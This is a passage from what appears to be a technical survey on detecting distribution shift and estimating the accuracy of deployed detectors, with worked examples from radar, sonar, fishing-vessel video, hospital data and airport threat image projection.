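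Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built such a martingale for robots that repeat a task. Each repetition is an episode, and the procedure after a new episode is:

1. Pair one image from it with a random image from a set of old episodes kept aside for this purpose.
2. Let a small network guess which of the two is newer.
3. Multiply the martingale by 1.46 if the guess is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong.
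4. Add the new image to the training data and update the network.

If nothing has changed, any network is right half the time, so the average factor is (1.46 + 0.54)/2 = 1 and the martingale's expected value stays the same. Luo and colleagues raised the alarm when the martingale reached 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%. Starting from 1, the martingale passes 100 after 13 right guesses in a row.

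The first test used a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The training images came from the morning and afternoon, and the new ones came from the evening, in chronological order. The new method raised an alarm after 14 images on average, while an older martingale based on distances between images took 161 and missed the change in 34 of 100 runs. In 300 runs without a change, the new method raised two false alarms.

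The hardware test used a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and docks in front of a printed target, as a spacecraft would. After each docking, the researchers stuck another white strip over the target to imitate chipped paint. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither of the two older methods they tried raised an alarm before the failure. The researchers describe only one such sequence, in which they increased the damage gradually. If the target had fallen off between two episodes, there would have been no time for a warning.

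This martingale also detects a change more slowly after a long quiet period. With no change, right and wrong guesses are equally common, and one of each multiplies the total by 1.46 × 0.54, or about 0.79. After a year of daily episodes the total is typically around 10⁻¹⁹, and reaching 100 would then take 128 right guesses in a row. Restarting the martingale at intervals avoids this, and *What Changed?* (2026) refers to a way of doing so with a guarantee. In the paper's tests on synthetic streams, a betting method raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

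Many older stream methods offer no such limit, and their settings trade detection speed against false alarms. ADWIN, for example, compares the older and newer parts of a window of adjustable length. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest methods, but was prone to false alarms. The more cautious Page–Hinkley method had few false alarms but responded later.

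### Consecutive echoes are not separate evidence

The martingale guarantee and the shuffling in the kernel test both require exchangeable observations. Luo and colleagues took only one image per episode because images from the same episode resemble each other, as do echoes from the same sea. Suppose a radar collects 10,000 echoes, but the echoes within each run of 100 are nearly identical. The window then holds about as much information as 100 independent echoes, and chance alone typically produces a gap of 8 or 9 percentage points between its scores and the reference. A test that treats all 10,000 echoes as independent raises an alarm at 1.4 points, so it will give a false alarm almost every time.

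If the reference set covers a whole year, a window from one calm week in July will differ from it even if the detector works well in July. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021) argues that "same distribution" is too strict a standard when the reference set is more varied than any short window can be. But a test that accepts every window of familiar observations would miss a camera frozen on a familiar image, which should raise an alarm.

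### Changes that do no harm, and harm that barely changes the data

An alarm shows only that the data have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a useful warning should ignore benign changes and respond to those that substantially worsen the model's performance. With R for the average loss, such as the error rate, and ε for the increase that operators will tolerate, a shift is harmful if

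R(new conditions) > R(old conditions) + ε

Night images from a harbour camera look very different from day images, but a detector trained on both may lose no accuracy at nightfall. Rabanser and colleagues found a comparable case when they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from half of the viewing directions and tested it on the other half. The shift test raised an alarm, but accuracy did not fall. Shaya's radar networks, by contrast, lost much of their accuracy at new viewing angles. A shift test would presumably raise an alarm in both cases, so the alarm alone would not show whether accuracy had fallen.

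The standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test images triggered an alarm over a harmless difference: the sixes lean slightly to the right in one set and are more open in the other. The p-value for the sixes was about 3 in 10 billion. A p-value measures how sure one can be that a difference exists, and with enough data even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value. With a million observations a day, a gap of 0.14 percentage points in the scores is enough for an alarm, and a slightly windier day could shift the scores by more than that. One of DataEval's tests deliberately counts no more than 75 observations, however large the batch, so that it raises an alarm only when the average has moved by at least about 0.2 standard deviations.

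When targets are rare, a test can miss a harmful change. Take again a system with a million observations a day, 10 of which contain a target, and suppose that all 10 suddenly get scores too low to be reported because the targets have changed. The share of scores below any cut-off then moves by at most 10 in a million. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect a gap that small, its threshold of 1.36/√n has to fall to 0.00001, which takes about 18 billion observations, or 50 years of data. Limiting the test to observations that the detector reports as targets would remove most of those without targets, but it would also exclude the missed targets.

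Pullu and colleagues found a milder version of this. When the changes they inserted altered fewer than 0.6% of the values in an artificial label column, neither of their two best tests could reliably distinguish changed from unchanged data.

### Do drift measures follow accuracy?

*Combine and Conquer* (2024) reports the most favourable result. The researchers fed a classifier a stream of photographs and increased the corruption in steps, using effects such as noise, blocky pixels and changed brightness. The moving average of a shift score had a correlation of 0.98 with the classifier's accuracy. But a high correlation was likely, because the rising corruption affected both. A harder test would use a stream in which some large changes were harmless and some small ones were harmful.

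Input data can change without a detectable loss of performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, the input distribution shifted over time, but a classifier trained on the first period showed no statistically significant loss of performance in later ones. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), a study of water pipes, calls the relation between drift and a model's loss "rather loose". A simple model may not reflect a real change in the data, and it may also be altered by a change that is irrelevant to the task.

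Video from cameras on fishing vessels is closer to surveillance data. In *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues trained object detectors on ordinary footage and set aside scenes with fog, darkness and other difficult conditions. One of the best configurations from *Failing Loudly* could not distinguish these scenes from familiar ones, because any short stretch of video covers only a small part of the training data and so looks shifted. To fix this, they compared the new images with only the most similar training images. The table shows how often the revised test raised an alarm.

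| Images in the window | 100 | 500 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.1% | 10.7% | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Separate test footage, moderate loss of accuracy | 0% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 99.9% |
| Fog, darkness and similar, larger loss | 5.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

The shifted set with the larger loss of accuracy needed fewer images for detection, as one would hope. But two shifted sets are too few to establish a relation, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues leave the link between p-values and loss of accuracy to future work. With 500 or more images, the false-alarm rate was about twice the intended 5%. Each window was drawn at random from the whole set, and the same number of consecutive video frames would hold less information. The researchers worry that real shifts may end before a ship has collected enough images.

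Monitoring the detector's confidence instead of its inputs filters out some harmless changes. According to DataEval, a test on the spread of the class probabilities ignores a change in lighting that doesn't make the classifier less certain, but it also misses confident errors. Miller and Durlik (2026), in *When Models Fail*, combined both kinds of monitoring for maritime data. In their tests, which used synthetic data with drift they had designed, the model's behaviour gave the main signal of degradation, and checks on the data mostly helped explain it.

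A monitor can test for harm directly when labels arrive, even if they arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average loss since monitoring began. This average reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. If the error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 50%, the running average takes another 43 days to pass 15%. The delay also depends on how much the loss increases, and the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) detects larger increases sooner. Other methods, such as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), try to test for harm without new labels.

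### Few tests on radar and sonar

Published applications of shift tests to radar, sonar or seismic detectors appear to be scarce. The radar study by Zang and colleagues estimates accuracy directly, without first testing for a shift. *AIDPS* (2023) uses several drift tests under water, but to protect a network of acoustic sensors against intruders rather than to find ships. *Evaluation of concept drift adaptation for acoustic scene classifier* (2021) monitors a program that recognises surroundings from their sound, and *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) works with radio signal strength. The detection rates in this section therefore come mainly from photographs, video and tables. Sea clutter is correlated and changes with each passing weather front, so shift tests on radar data would probably raise more false alarms than these studies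 suggest.

### Is an alarm about a harmless change worth a check?

Luo and colleagues defend alarms that come before any loss of performance. A bolt can loosen for months while the machine works normally, and then fall out. Someone who monitors only performance won't notice a problem until then, but a test on the data may detect the loosening. Other parts of a system can also compensate for a failing component, which hides its errors until several components drift together. Similarly, a receiver that slowly loses sensitivity could at first miss only the faintest targets, because strong echoes would still be well above the threshold.

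Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes and how many alarms there are. To limit the work, Rabanser and colleagues propose that an expert label only the new observations that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as new, then compare those labels with the detector's outputs. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the observations, or 10 to 100 images in a window of 10,000, was enough to distinguish harmful from harmless changes.

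Their images all belonged to one of the known classes, in roughly equal numbers. A day of radar data might instead contain 10 targets among a million observations, and the 100 strangest echoes might all be rain. The expert could confirm that the detector correctly ignored all of them and still not know whether it would find a ship.

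## Can accuracy be estimated without knowing the true answers?

Suppose 20% of a coastal radar's observations are weak, slow echoes, and its detector calls all of them empty. Small boats cause 1% of these echoes in world A and 30% in world B, and waves cause the rest. The two worlds are otherwise identical, and in both the boats' echoes look exactly like those of the waves. The detector correctly reports targets in 5% of all observations, and the remaining 75% contain no targets.

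| Share of all observations | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that the detector reports | 5% | 5% |
| Targets among the weak echoes | 0.2% | 6% |
| All targets | 5.2% | 11% |
| **Share of targets missed** | **4%** | **55%** |

The sensor data are the same in both worlds, so everything a program can calculate from them is also the same, including scores, confidence and the results of shift tests. Any estimate of the detection probability is therefore the same too, and it must be badly wrong in at least one of the worlds, no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected.

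### The general limit

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even if developers perfectly know both the old distribution of data and labels and the new distribution of data, they can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the data. Every estimation method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its developers state it.

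Older work studies the related problem of learning to classify in new conditions from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even when P(y | x) stays the same, learning can fail unless the old and new inputs are similar and some single classifier does well on both. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

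A bound that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, reproduces from this line of work shows where the difficulty lies. Apart from a term for the limited amount of training data, it is

new error ≤ old error + difference between the inputs + change in the labelling rule

A detector has an error of 0.2% in world A and then moves to world B, where the inputs are distributed the same way. But the probability of a target is 29 percentage points higher in 20% of the observations, which adds 5.8 points. The total is 6%, exactly the detector's error in world B. Unlabelled data can reveal a difference between the inputs, but not this change in the labelling rule.

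Operators can still calculate a range if they can put a limit on what they don't know. For example, if they are sure boats cause at most 5% of the weak echoes, then missed targets make up at most 1% of all observations, and the detector misses at most 17% of targets. They would need to get that limit from a source other than the radar data, such as earlier patrols. The methods below give a single number instead of a range, so they need stronger assumptions.

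### If only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same, so each kind of observation keeps its old error rate and only becomes more or less common. Developers can then reuse old labelled examples by weighting them to match the new data:

estimated error = average of w(x) × (1 if the detector was wrong, 0 if it was right)

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose the old data contain 1,000 targets, 900 in calm water and 100 in rough water. The detector found 95% of the calm-water targets and 50% of the rough-water targets, or 90.5% overall. Rough water now accounts for 60% of observations instead of 10%, and an observation is equally likely to contain a target in either condition. Each calm-water example gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, and each rough-water example gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The estimated detection probability falls to 68%.

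The 100 rough-water examples now carry 60% of the weight, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 265 equally weighted examples. Weighting can't produce an estimate for rough water if the old data contains none. Real observations also don't come sorted into two kinds, so developers have to estimate the weights, for instance with a domain classifier that gives each observation a probability d of being new. If the classifier was trained on equal amounts of old and new data, the weight is d/(1 − d).

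Reweighting fails in world B because the inputs are the same as in world A, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 4% missed targets. Reweighting can also do harm when developers use it to retrain a classifier. Ben David and colleagues show that, for some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable data, it greatly improves learning in one task and greatly worsens it in the other.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that three existing estimators performed worst when performance had changed a lot, which is when operators most need a good estimate. The paper's own method did better in the same test, but the test used a simple linear model and shifted only a few of the inputs.

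### If only the number of targets changes

Under label shift, the detection probability P_d and the false-alarm probability P_fa stay the same. The share r of observations that the detector reports depends only on the target frequency p:

r = p × P_d + (1 − p) × P_fa

p = (r − P_fa) / (P_d − P_fa)

If P_d is 0.9, P_fa is 0.02 and the detector reports a target in 6.4% of observations, then 5% of observations contain targets and about 70% of the alerts are real.

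With several target types, the calculation uses an error table C, which records how often the detector gave each answer for each true type in the old data. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) writes the solution as

w = C⁻¹ q

where q lists the share of each answer in the new data and w gives the factor by which each type has become more common. The table has to be invertible, which it is if the detector is reasonably accurate on every type. The paper also carries the uncertainty in the measured shares through the calculation.

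This correction is useful for estimating overall accuracy and the share of alerts that are real, but it cannot be used to tell whether a detector has begun to miss more targets, because the formula assumes the detection probability has not changed. Suppose the target frequency stays at 5% and the detection probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The detector then reports targets in 4.4% of observations, and the formula gives a target frequency of 2.7%, so operators would wrongly conclude that targets had become rarer by nearly half.

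When targets are rare, chance variation makes even their frequency hard to estimate. In the earlier surveillance example, with 10 targets a day, the daily count of alerts varies by about 10, so the estimated number of targets varies by about 12, which is more than the actual number.

The two assumptions can also contradict each other on the same data. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for empty observations and on 2 for targets. The detector reports a target when the score is above 1. Half the old observations were targets, and the new scores fit a mixture of 90% the lower curve and 10% the upper one.

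| Assumption | Estimated share of targets | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target frequency changed | 10% | 84% |
| Only the inputs changed | 28% | 62% |

Garg and colleagues use an example of this form to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions. Overall accuracy is 84% in both rows because the curves are symmetrical, so estimating accuracy alone would hide the difference in missed targets. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes the assumptions somewhat by letting the target frequency and a few features change together, but everything else must still stay the same.

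### Counting answers with low confidence

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, doesn't name a kind of shift in advance. It works in two steps:

1. On old labelled data, find the confidence limit below which the share of answers equals the error rate. If the detector was wrong 8% of the time, choose the limit so that 8% of its answers fall below it.
2. On new data, count the share of answers below the same limit and report it as the error rate.

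Some confident answers can be wrong as long as an equal number of unconfident ones are right, so the limit doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The method assumes that this balance still holds after the shift.

Garg and colleagues compared it with four alternatives, all after temperature scaling on old data. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The reweighting method calculated its weights from the classifier's confidence alone. The change-in-confidence method adjusts the error rate on old data by the change in average confidence between old and new data.

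| New data | Reweighting | Average confidence | Change in confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Newly collected photographs | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Objects, familiar sub-types | 17.2 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| Objects, new sub-types | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

Thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimates in every row, and an error of 2 or 3 points would be small enough for many decisions. But even this method was off by 20 points in the last row, which matters most for surveillance. That row is comparable to training a network on trawlers as the class "fishing vessel" and then applying it to other kinds of fishing boat.

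Garg and colleagues also analyse an artificial task with one reliable cue and one shortcut. The method estimates accuracy exactly if only the connection between the shortcut and the class changes. This is encouraging because the grass behind the vehicles in MSTAR was such a shortcut. But the method can overestimate accuracy if the reliable cue loses its strongest values, as could happen when all of a radar's targets become fainter.

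Estimates of overall accuracy say little when targets are rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore extend confidence-based methods to other measures, including the detection probability. Calibrated target probabilities make this possible:

estimated detection probability = (sum of target probabilities over reported observations) / (sum over all observations)

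Ordinary calibration applies the same correction to every class. Networks trained on few targets tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so a single correction can widen the gap between classes. Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several confidence scores. In 6,572 test settings with ordinary and medical images, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks and by more than half in tasks that label each pixel.

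The corrections still come from old labelled data, so a detector calibrated in world A would assign every weak echo in world B a target probability of 1%, and the formula would again give 4% missed targets. The probabilities must also be very precise when targets are rare. Over a million observations, an average error of 0.001 percentage points changes the estimated number of targets by 10, which is as many as there are in the surveillance example.

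Another approach, described in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026), is to collect many labelled datasets, measure how each differs from the training data, and train a second program to predict accuracy from those differences. This requires future shifts to resemble those in the collected datasets. Garg and colleagues tried a simple version, fitting a line that relates the drop in confidence to accuracy on familiar sub-types of animal. On new sub-types, the fit reduced the estimation error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points without a fit.

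### Agreement between networks

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points will sometimes disagree, and their disagreement rate can be used to estimate their error rate. For example, suppose 10% of such networks would call a certain kind of echo a target, and 10% of these echoes really come from targets. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree.

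This works because the share of networks that answer "target" matches the share of echoes that come from targets. This form of calibration has to hold in the new conditions. It fails in world B, where the networks never disagree about the weak echoes because they all call them empty, although 30% contain targets. The method did poorly in some of the tests by Garg and colleagues, with an average error of 24 points on handwritten digits from other collections.

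*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to avoid such shared mistakes by adding an outside foundation model. It rescales the outside model's probabilities to match the deployed model's, blends the two with more weight on the more confident one, and measures how often the deployed model agrees with the blend. The paper reports consistent improvements over other estimators. For radar, the method would depend heavily on finding an outside model that makes different mistakes. In Shaya's tests, the radar foundation model SARATR-X relied on the background even more than the ordinary network did.

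### D3M, a test for harmful disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement between models to decide whether to raise an alarm, not to estimate an error rate. Their method, D3M, relies on the fact that more than one model usually fits the training data. One rule might recognise ships by the strength of the echo and another by its steadiness, with both working equally well in calm water. If the two rules give different answers in a storm, the training data aren't enough to determine which is right, and the deployed detector may be using the wrong one.

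In practice the method works as follows:

1. **Train.** The developers give the network a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of one fixed score. The network's official answer comes from the average.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of old observations that played no part in training. For this batch they sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores, and record the highest rate at which any set differs from the official answers. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
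3. **Monitor.** They calculate the same maximum for a batch of new observations, of the same size. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarm goes off if the new maximum reaches the level that only the top 10% of the old ones exceeded.

Monitoring needs no labels or training data, and little computing power. But the sampling Nguyen and colleagues describe draws an answer for each observation separately. The maximum then depends mainly on how uncertain the network is about each observation, and much less on whether some other consistent rule would give different answers for a whole group of them. So the practical method is closer to a test of average confidence than the idea behind it suggests.

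### What D3M guarantees

The mathematical results apply to an idealised two-class version of the method. It finds the model that disagrees most with the deployed detector, among all models of a given type whose error on old data is at most ε. This largest disagreement is D_old on the old data and D_new on the new data. The alarm tests whether D_new is larger than D_old.

If no alternative model disagrees with the detector more on new data than on old, the test's false-alarm probability is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If D_new is larger than D_old, the test detects this with high probability given enough new observations. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of new observations needed.

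The alarm also has a proven blind spot. Suppose ε is 3%, so two models can disagree on at most 6% of the old data. One alternative model disagrees with the detector on 1% of the old data and 5% of the new, which could be a sign of real trouble. Another disagrees on 6% of the old data and 4% of the new. The maximum disagreement then falls from 6% on the old data to 5% on the new, and no amount of data will make the alarm reliable in this case. A more accurate detector reduces this risk because a smaller ε allows less disagreement on the old data.

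Nguyen and colleagues link disagreement to lost accuracy by assuming that the true labelling rule hasn't changed and that it is among the models considered. A detector that becomes less accurate then disagrees more with the true rule, so a harmful shift always increases its disagreement with at least one of those models.

The proof that increased disagreement implies harm doesn't apply to any real shift. It requires disagreement to grow by at least twice the difference between old and new inputs, plus twice the old error, but disagreement can't grow by more than the difference itself. If the difference is 10%, disagreement can grow by at most 10 percentage points, while the proof requires at least 20. A harmless change can raise the alarm if the detector stays right while the alternatives go wrong, and the guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover that case.

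World B violates the assumption that the labelling rule stays the same. Its data are the same as world A's, so D3M would raise an alarm there only by chance.

### How D3M performed

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the method on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often the method raised an alarm at a false-alarm level of 10%.

| Observations in the batch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
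|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Newly collected small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 observations, an older disagreement method called Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the changes, so D3M was not clearly better. Unlike D3M, Detectron has to keep the training data and adjust a network during monitoring. A shift test on the classifier's outputs detected only 12% of the changes in the photographs, but a domain classifier detected 98% of the changes in the heart patients.

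These detection rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts, which an operator can't do before a shift has happened. They also repeated the experiment until they had 10 runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data, and counted only those. Because all three shifts were harmful, a method that reacted to every change would have scored just as well.

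A hospital dataset with more than 200,000 patients gave a better test of that. The model, trained on records from before 2018, predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, although the data changed. D3M raised few alarms over that period, fewer than the methods it was compared with. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected it.

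In the second experiment, the death rate changed as well as the inputs, from 0.8% in the younger group to 7.8% in the oldest. But the method raised few alarms in the harmless case and many in the harmful one, which is what operators would want. This result is the best evidence for the method, though it comes from a single dataset.

### Repeating a change on old data

If engineers know what has changed, they can make the same change to old labelled data and measure the effect on accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for business data. One model in the paper predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity can fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros,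 which doesn't affect whether they cancel.

They first tested two estimators that each assume one of these causes. Reweighting assumes that the customers changed. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording changed. It matches new records to old ones so that the total difference between matched records is as small as possible, then gives each new record the label of its match. The table shows the error in the estimated F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of cancellations found with the share of alerts that were correct.

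| What changed | Assume the score stayed the same | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the assumption was wrong, both estimators did worse than repeating the old score. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), which also estimates labels by transport, similarly states that estimation without labels is feasible only under additional constraints.

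Leest and colleagues therefore combine the two. They use the system's logs to identify which fault occurred, apply the same fault to old labelled records, and weight those records to match the current customers, using only features that the fault left intact. Then they run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the labels. Across 12 public datasets with artificially removed values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, against 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for reusing the old score.

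The method also showed which faults were worth repairing. In one week of a simulated 12-week deployment, a database fault affected many customers but reduced accuracy only slightly, while a changed payment code reduced it the most. But the estimate missed a sharp loss of performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled for unknown reasons. The main tests also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault.

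The same approach could work for some radar faults. Suppose a corroded connector between the antenna and the receiver halves the amplitude of everything passing through it but doesn't change the receiver's own noise. Engineers who have measured this loss could halve the amplitude of old labelled recordings. That would also cut the receiver noise in the recordings to a quarter of its normal power, so they would add fresh noise to supply the other three quarters. The fraction of targets detected in the altered recordings would then estimate the detector's current detection probability, as long as nothing else had changed.

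### Tests on radar and sonar

Zang and colleagues tested label-free accuracy estimation on marine radar and found discouraging errors of 31% to 38% for existing methods. If those are percentage points of accuracy, a constant guess would do about as well. With five classes, accuracy normally lies between 20% (chance) and 100%, and within that range a guess of 60% is never wrong by more than 40 points.

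The other studies in this section didn't use radar or sonar. Garg and colleagues worked with images and text, Nguyen and colleagues with images and patient records, and Leest and colleagues with tabular data. *DAPPER* (2021) comes closer, since it estimates accuracy for programs that interpret mobile sensor data, but it assumes that only the inputs change. A sonar crew therefore can't assume that accuracy estimates will be off by only a few points, as they were on satellite images.

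### Which assumptions are plausible at sea?

A new type of vessel violates the label shift assumption because it changes what echoes from targets look like. The covariate shift assumption can also fail. If the new vessel's echoes resemble nothing in the old data, there are no old examples to represent them. If they resemble echoes from waves, the probability that such an echo comes from a target has changed. Disagreement between networks is more promising for unfamiliar echoes, because training does little to determine how networks classify them and different networks may classify them differently, but it doesn't help when the vessel's echoes look like those from waves.

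A changed seabed alters the sound that reaches the hydrophone, so here too targets no longer sound as they did before. Reweighting is plausible if the old labelled recordings come from many places, including some with a similar seabed. Otherwise engineers could try to simulate the new seabed and pass old labelled sounds through the simulation. They would need to know the new seabed's properties and have recordings made close to the ships, before the old seabed had distorted the sound. Even then the estimate could be far off, as in the sea trials of Qian and colleagues.

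An opponent who imitates harmless traffic creates world B on purpose. A smuggler might use an ordinary fishing boat, follow the usual routes and keep to the usual speed. The radar data stay the same while the share of fishing boats that are targets rises. Such an opponent may also look for disguises that every network confidently classifies as harmless, which defeats both thresholded confidence and disagreement. To find out how many smugglers the detector misses, someone has to board some of the boats it classified as harmless.

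## How can a system in use be checked against known answers?

To measure how many targets a detector misses, operators need targets that they know are there. How many they need depends on how large a loss they want to notice. Suppose the detection probability used to be p₀ and may have fallen to p₁. Operators test the detector on n known targets and raise an alarm if it finds too few. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing the fall, the number is roughly

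n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the matching numbers of standard deviations on a normal curve. To notice a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, they need about 69 known targets. A healthy detector misses about 7 of them and a degraded one about 14, so the alarm limit lies near 11. A fall to 0.85 takes about 250 targets, but for a collapse to 0.5 eight are enough, with an alarm at three misses.

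If one real target passes each month, operators need almost six years to collect 69, even if they learn of every one. They therefore have to make their own targets or find another source of known answers.

### Reflectors, test flights and echo repeaters

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar wave back the way it came. Engineers can calculate how strong its echo should be. For triangular plates with inner edges of length a, the radar cross section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects, is at most

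σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where λ is the wavelength. With half-metre edges and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, that is about 290 square metres. Doerry (2008), in *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing*, warns that the reflector's orientation, the ground nearby and the mounting can significantly affect the accuracy of such a test.

A detector will almost always find a bright reference target, so measuring the strength of the echo is more useful than counting hits and misses. If the echo drops by 6 decibels overnight, one measurement is enough to show that the radar has lost sensitivity. Falconi, Montopoli and colleagues used a large metal roof as a permanent target of this kind, with fairly good results (*Weather radar performance monitoring using a metallic-grid ground-scatterer*, 2017). Heine, Devlin and Van Dyke describe a device that gives the radar an echo free of clutter, for continuous or periodic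 checks (*A unique radar calibration target*, 2012).

These objects test the sensor. Testing a learned detector as well requires a target that resembles the real ones, which usually means hiring a boat or an aircraft. *TM 11-5840-281-35/1*, a US Army radar manual, describes an economical way to do this. When the radar enters service, an aircraft flies along one bearing and technicians keep a permanent record of the results. Later flights follow the same bearing, and if their results match the record, the technicians can assume that coverage in other directions is intact too. That assumption is reasonable for a fault like a weak transmitter, which affects every direction, but a learned detector might fail only over a stretch of rough water that the aircraft never crosses.

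Crews can test an active sonar with an echo repeater, an underwater device that receives the sonar's pulse and sends back an imitation of a submarine's echo. For passive sonar, an underwater loudspeaker can play the recorded sound of a ship. In both cases the sound travels through the actual water, so the test includes the distortions caused by the seabed and that day's water temperature. But it covers only the places where the crew lowers the device, and only echoes and ships that have been recorded or modelled.

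### Inserting targets into the data

Airports have a cheaper method, called threat image projection. Software inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who watch radar screens.

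Threat image projection tests people, but engineers could test a learned detector in the same way. In the radar notation used earlier, they would take an observation x from a range cell that is probably empty and add a recorded or simulated echo s:

x_test = x + s

A system that processes a million observations a day could easily run 69 such tests daily, so known targets would no longer be scarce. However, an inserted echo bypasses the antenna and receiver. If a corroded connector halves the amplitude of real echoes, their power drops to a quarter, and the detection probability for the fluctuating target in the earlier CFAR example falls from 0.87 to 0.59. The inserted echoes keep their full strength, so the test still gives 0.87.

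The airport data also show that screeners can find a smaller share of real targets than of inserted ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared about 1.2 million insertions at a European airport over four years with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of the inserted images should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats.

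Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Results on inserted targets may therefore reveal a change in performance even when they overstate how good performance is.

Scores on inserted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had memorized the images. The airport's libraries held only about 1,000 images each, at least a tenth of which were replaced every year. Software doesn't learn test images just from being tested on them, but it will if its developers include them in the next round of training.

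Images with weapons inserted by software can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged that 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The share was 8% for weapons inserted into bags, but 65% for those inserted among loose items in a tray. A network could respond to such flaws instead of the weapon, particularly if its training data also contained images with inserted weapons.

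Even when test targets are inserted flawlessly, they cover only the kinds of target that someone thought to include. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the items screeners have to find, but nobody has a complete list of the boats smugglers use.

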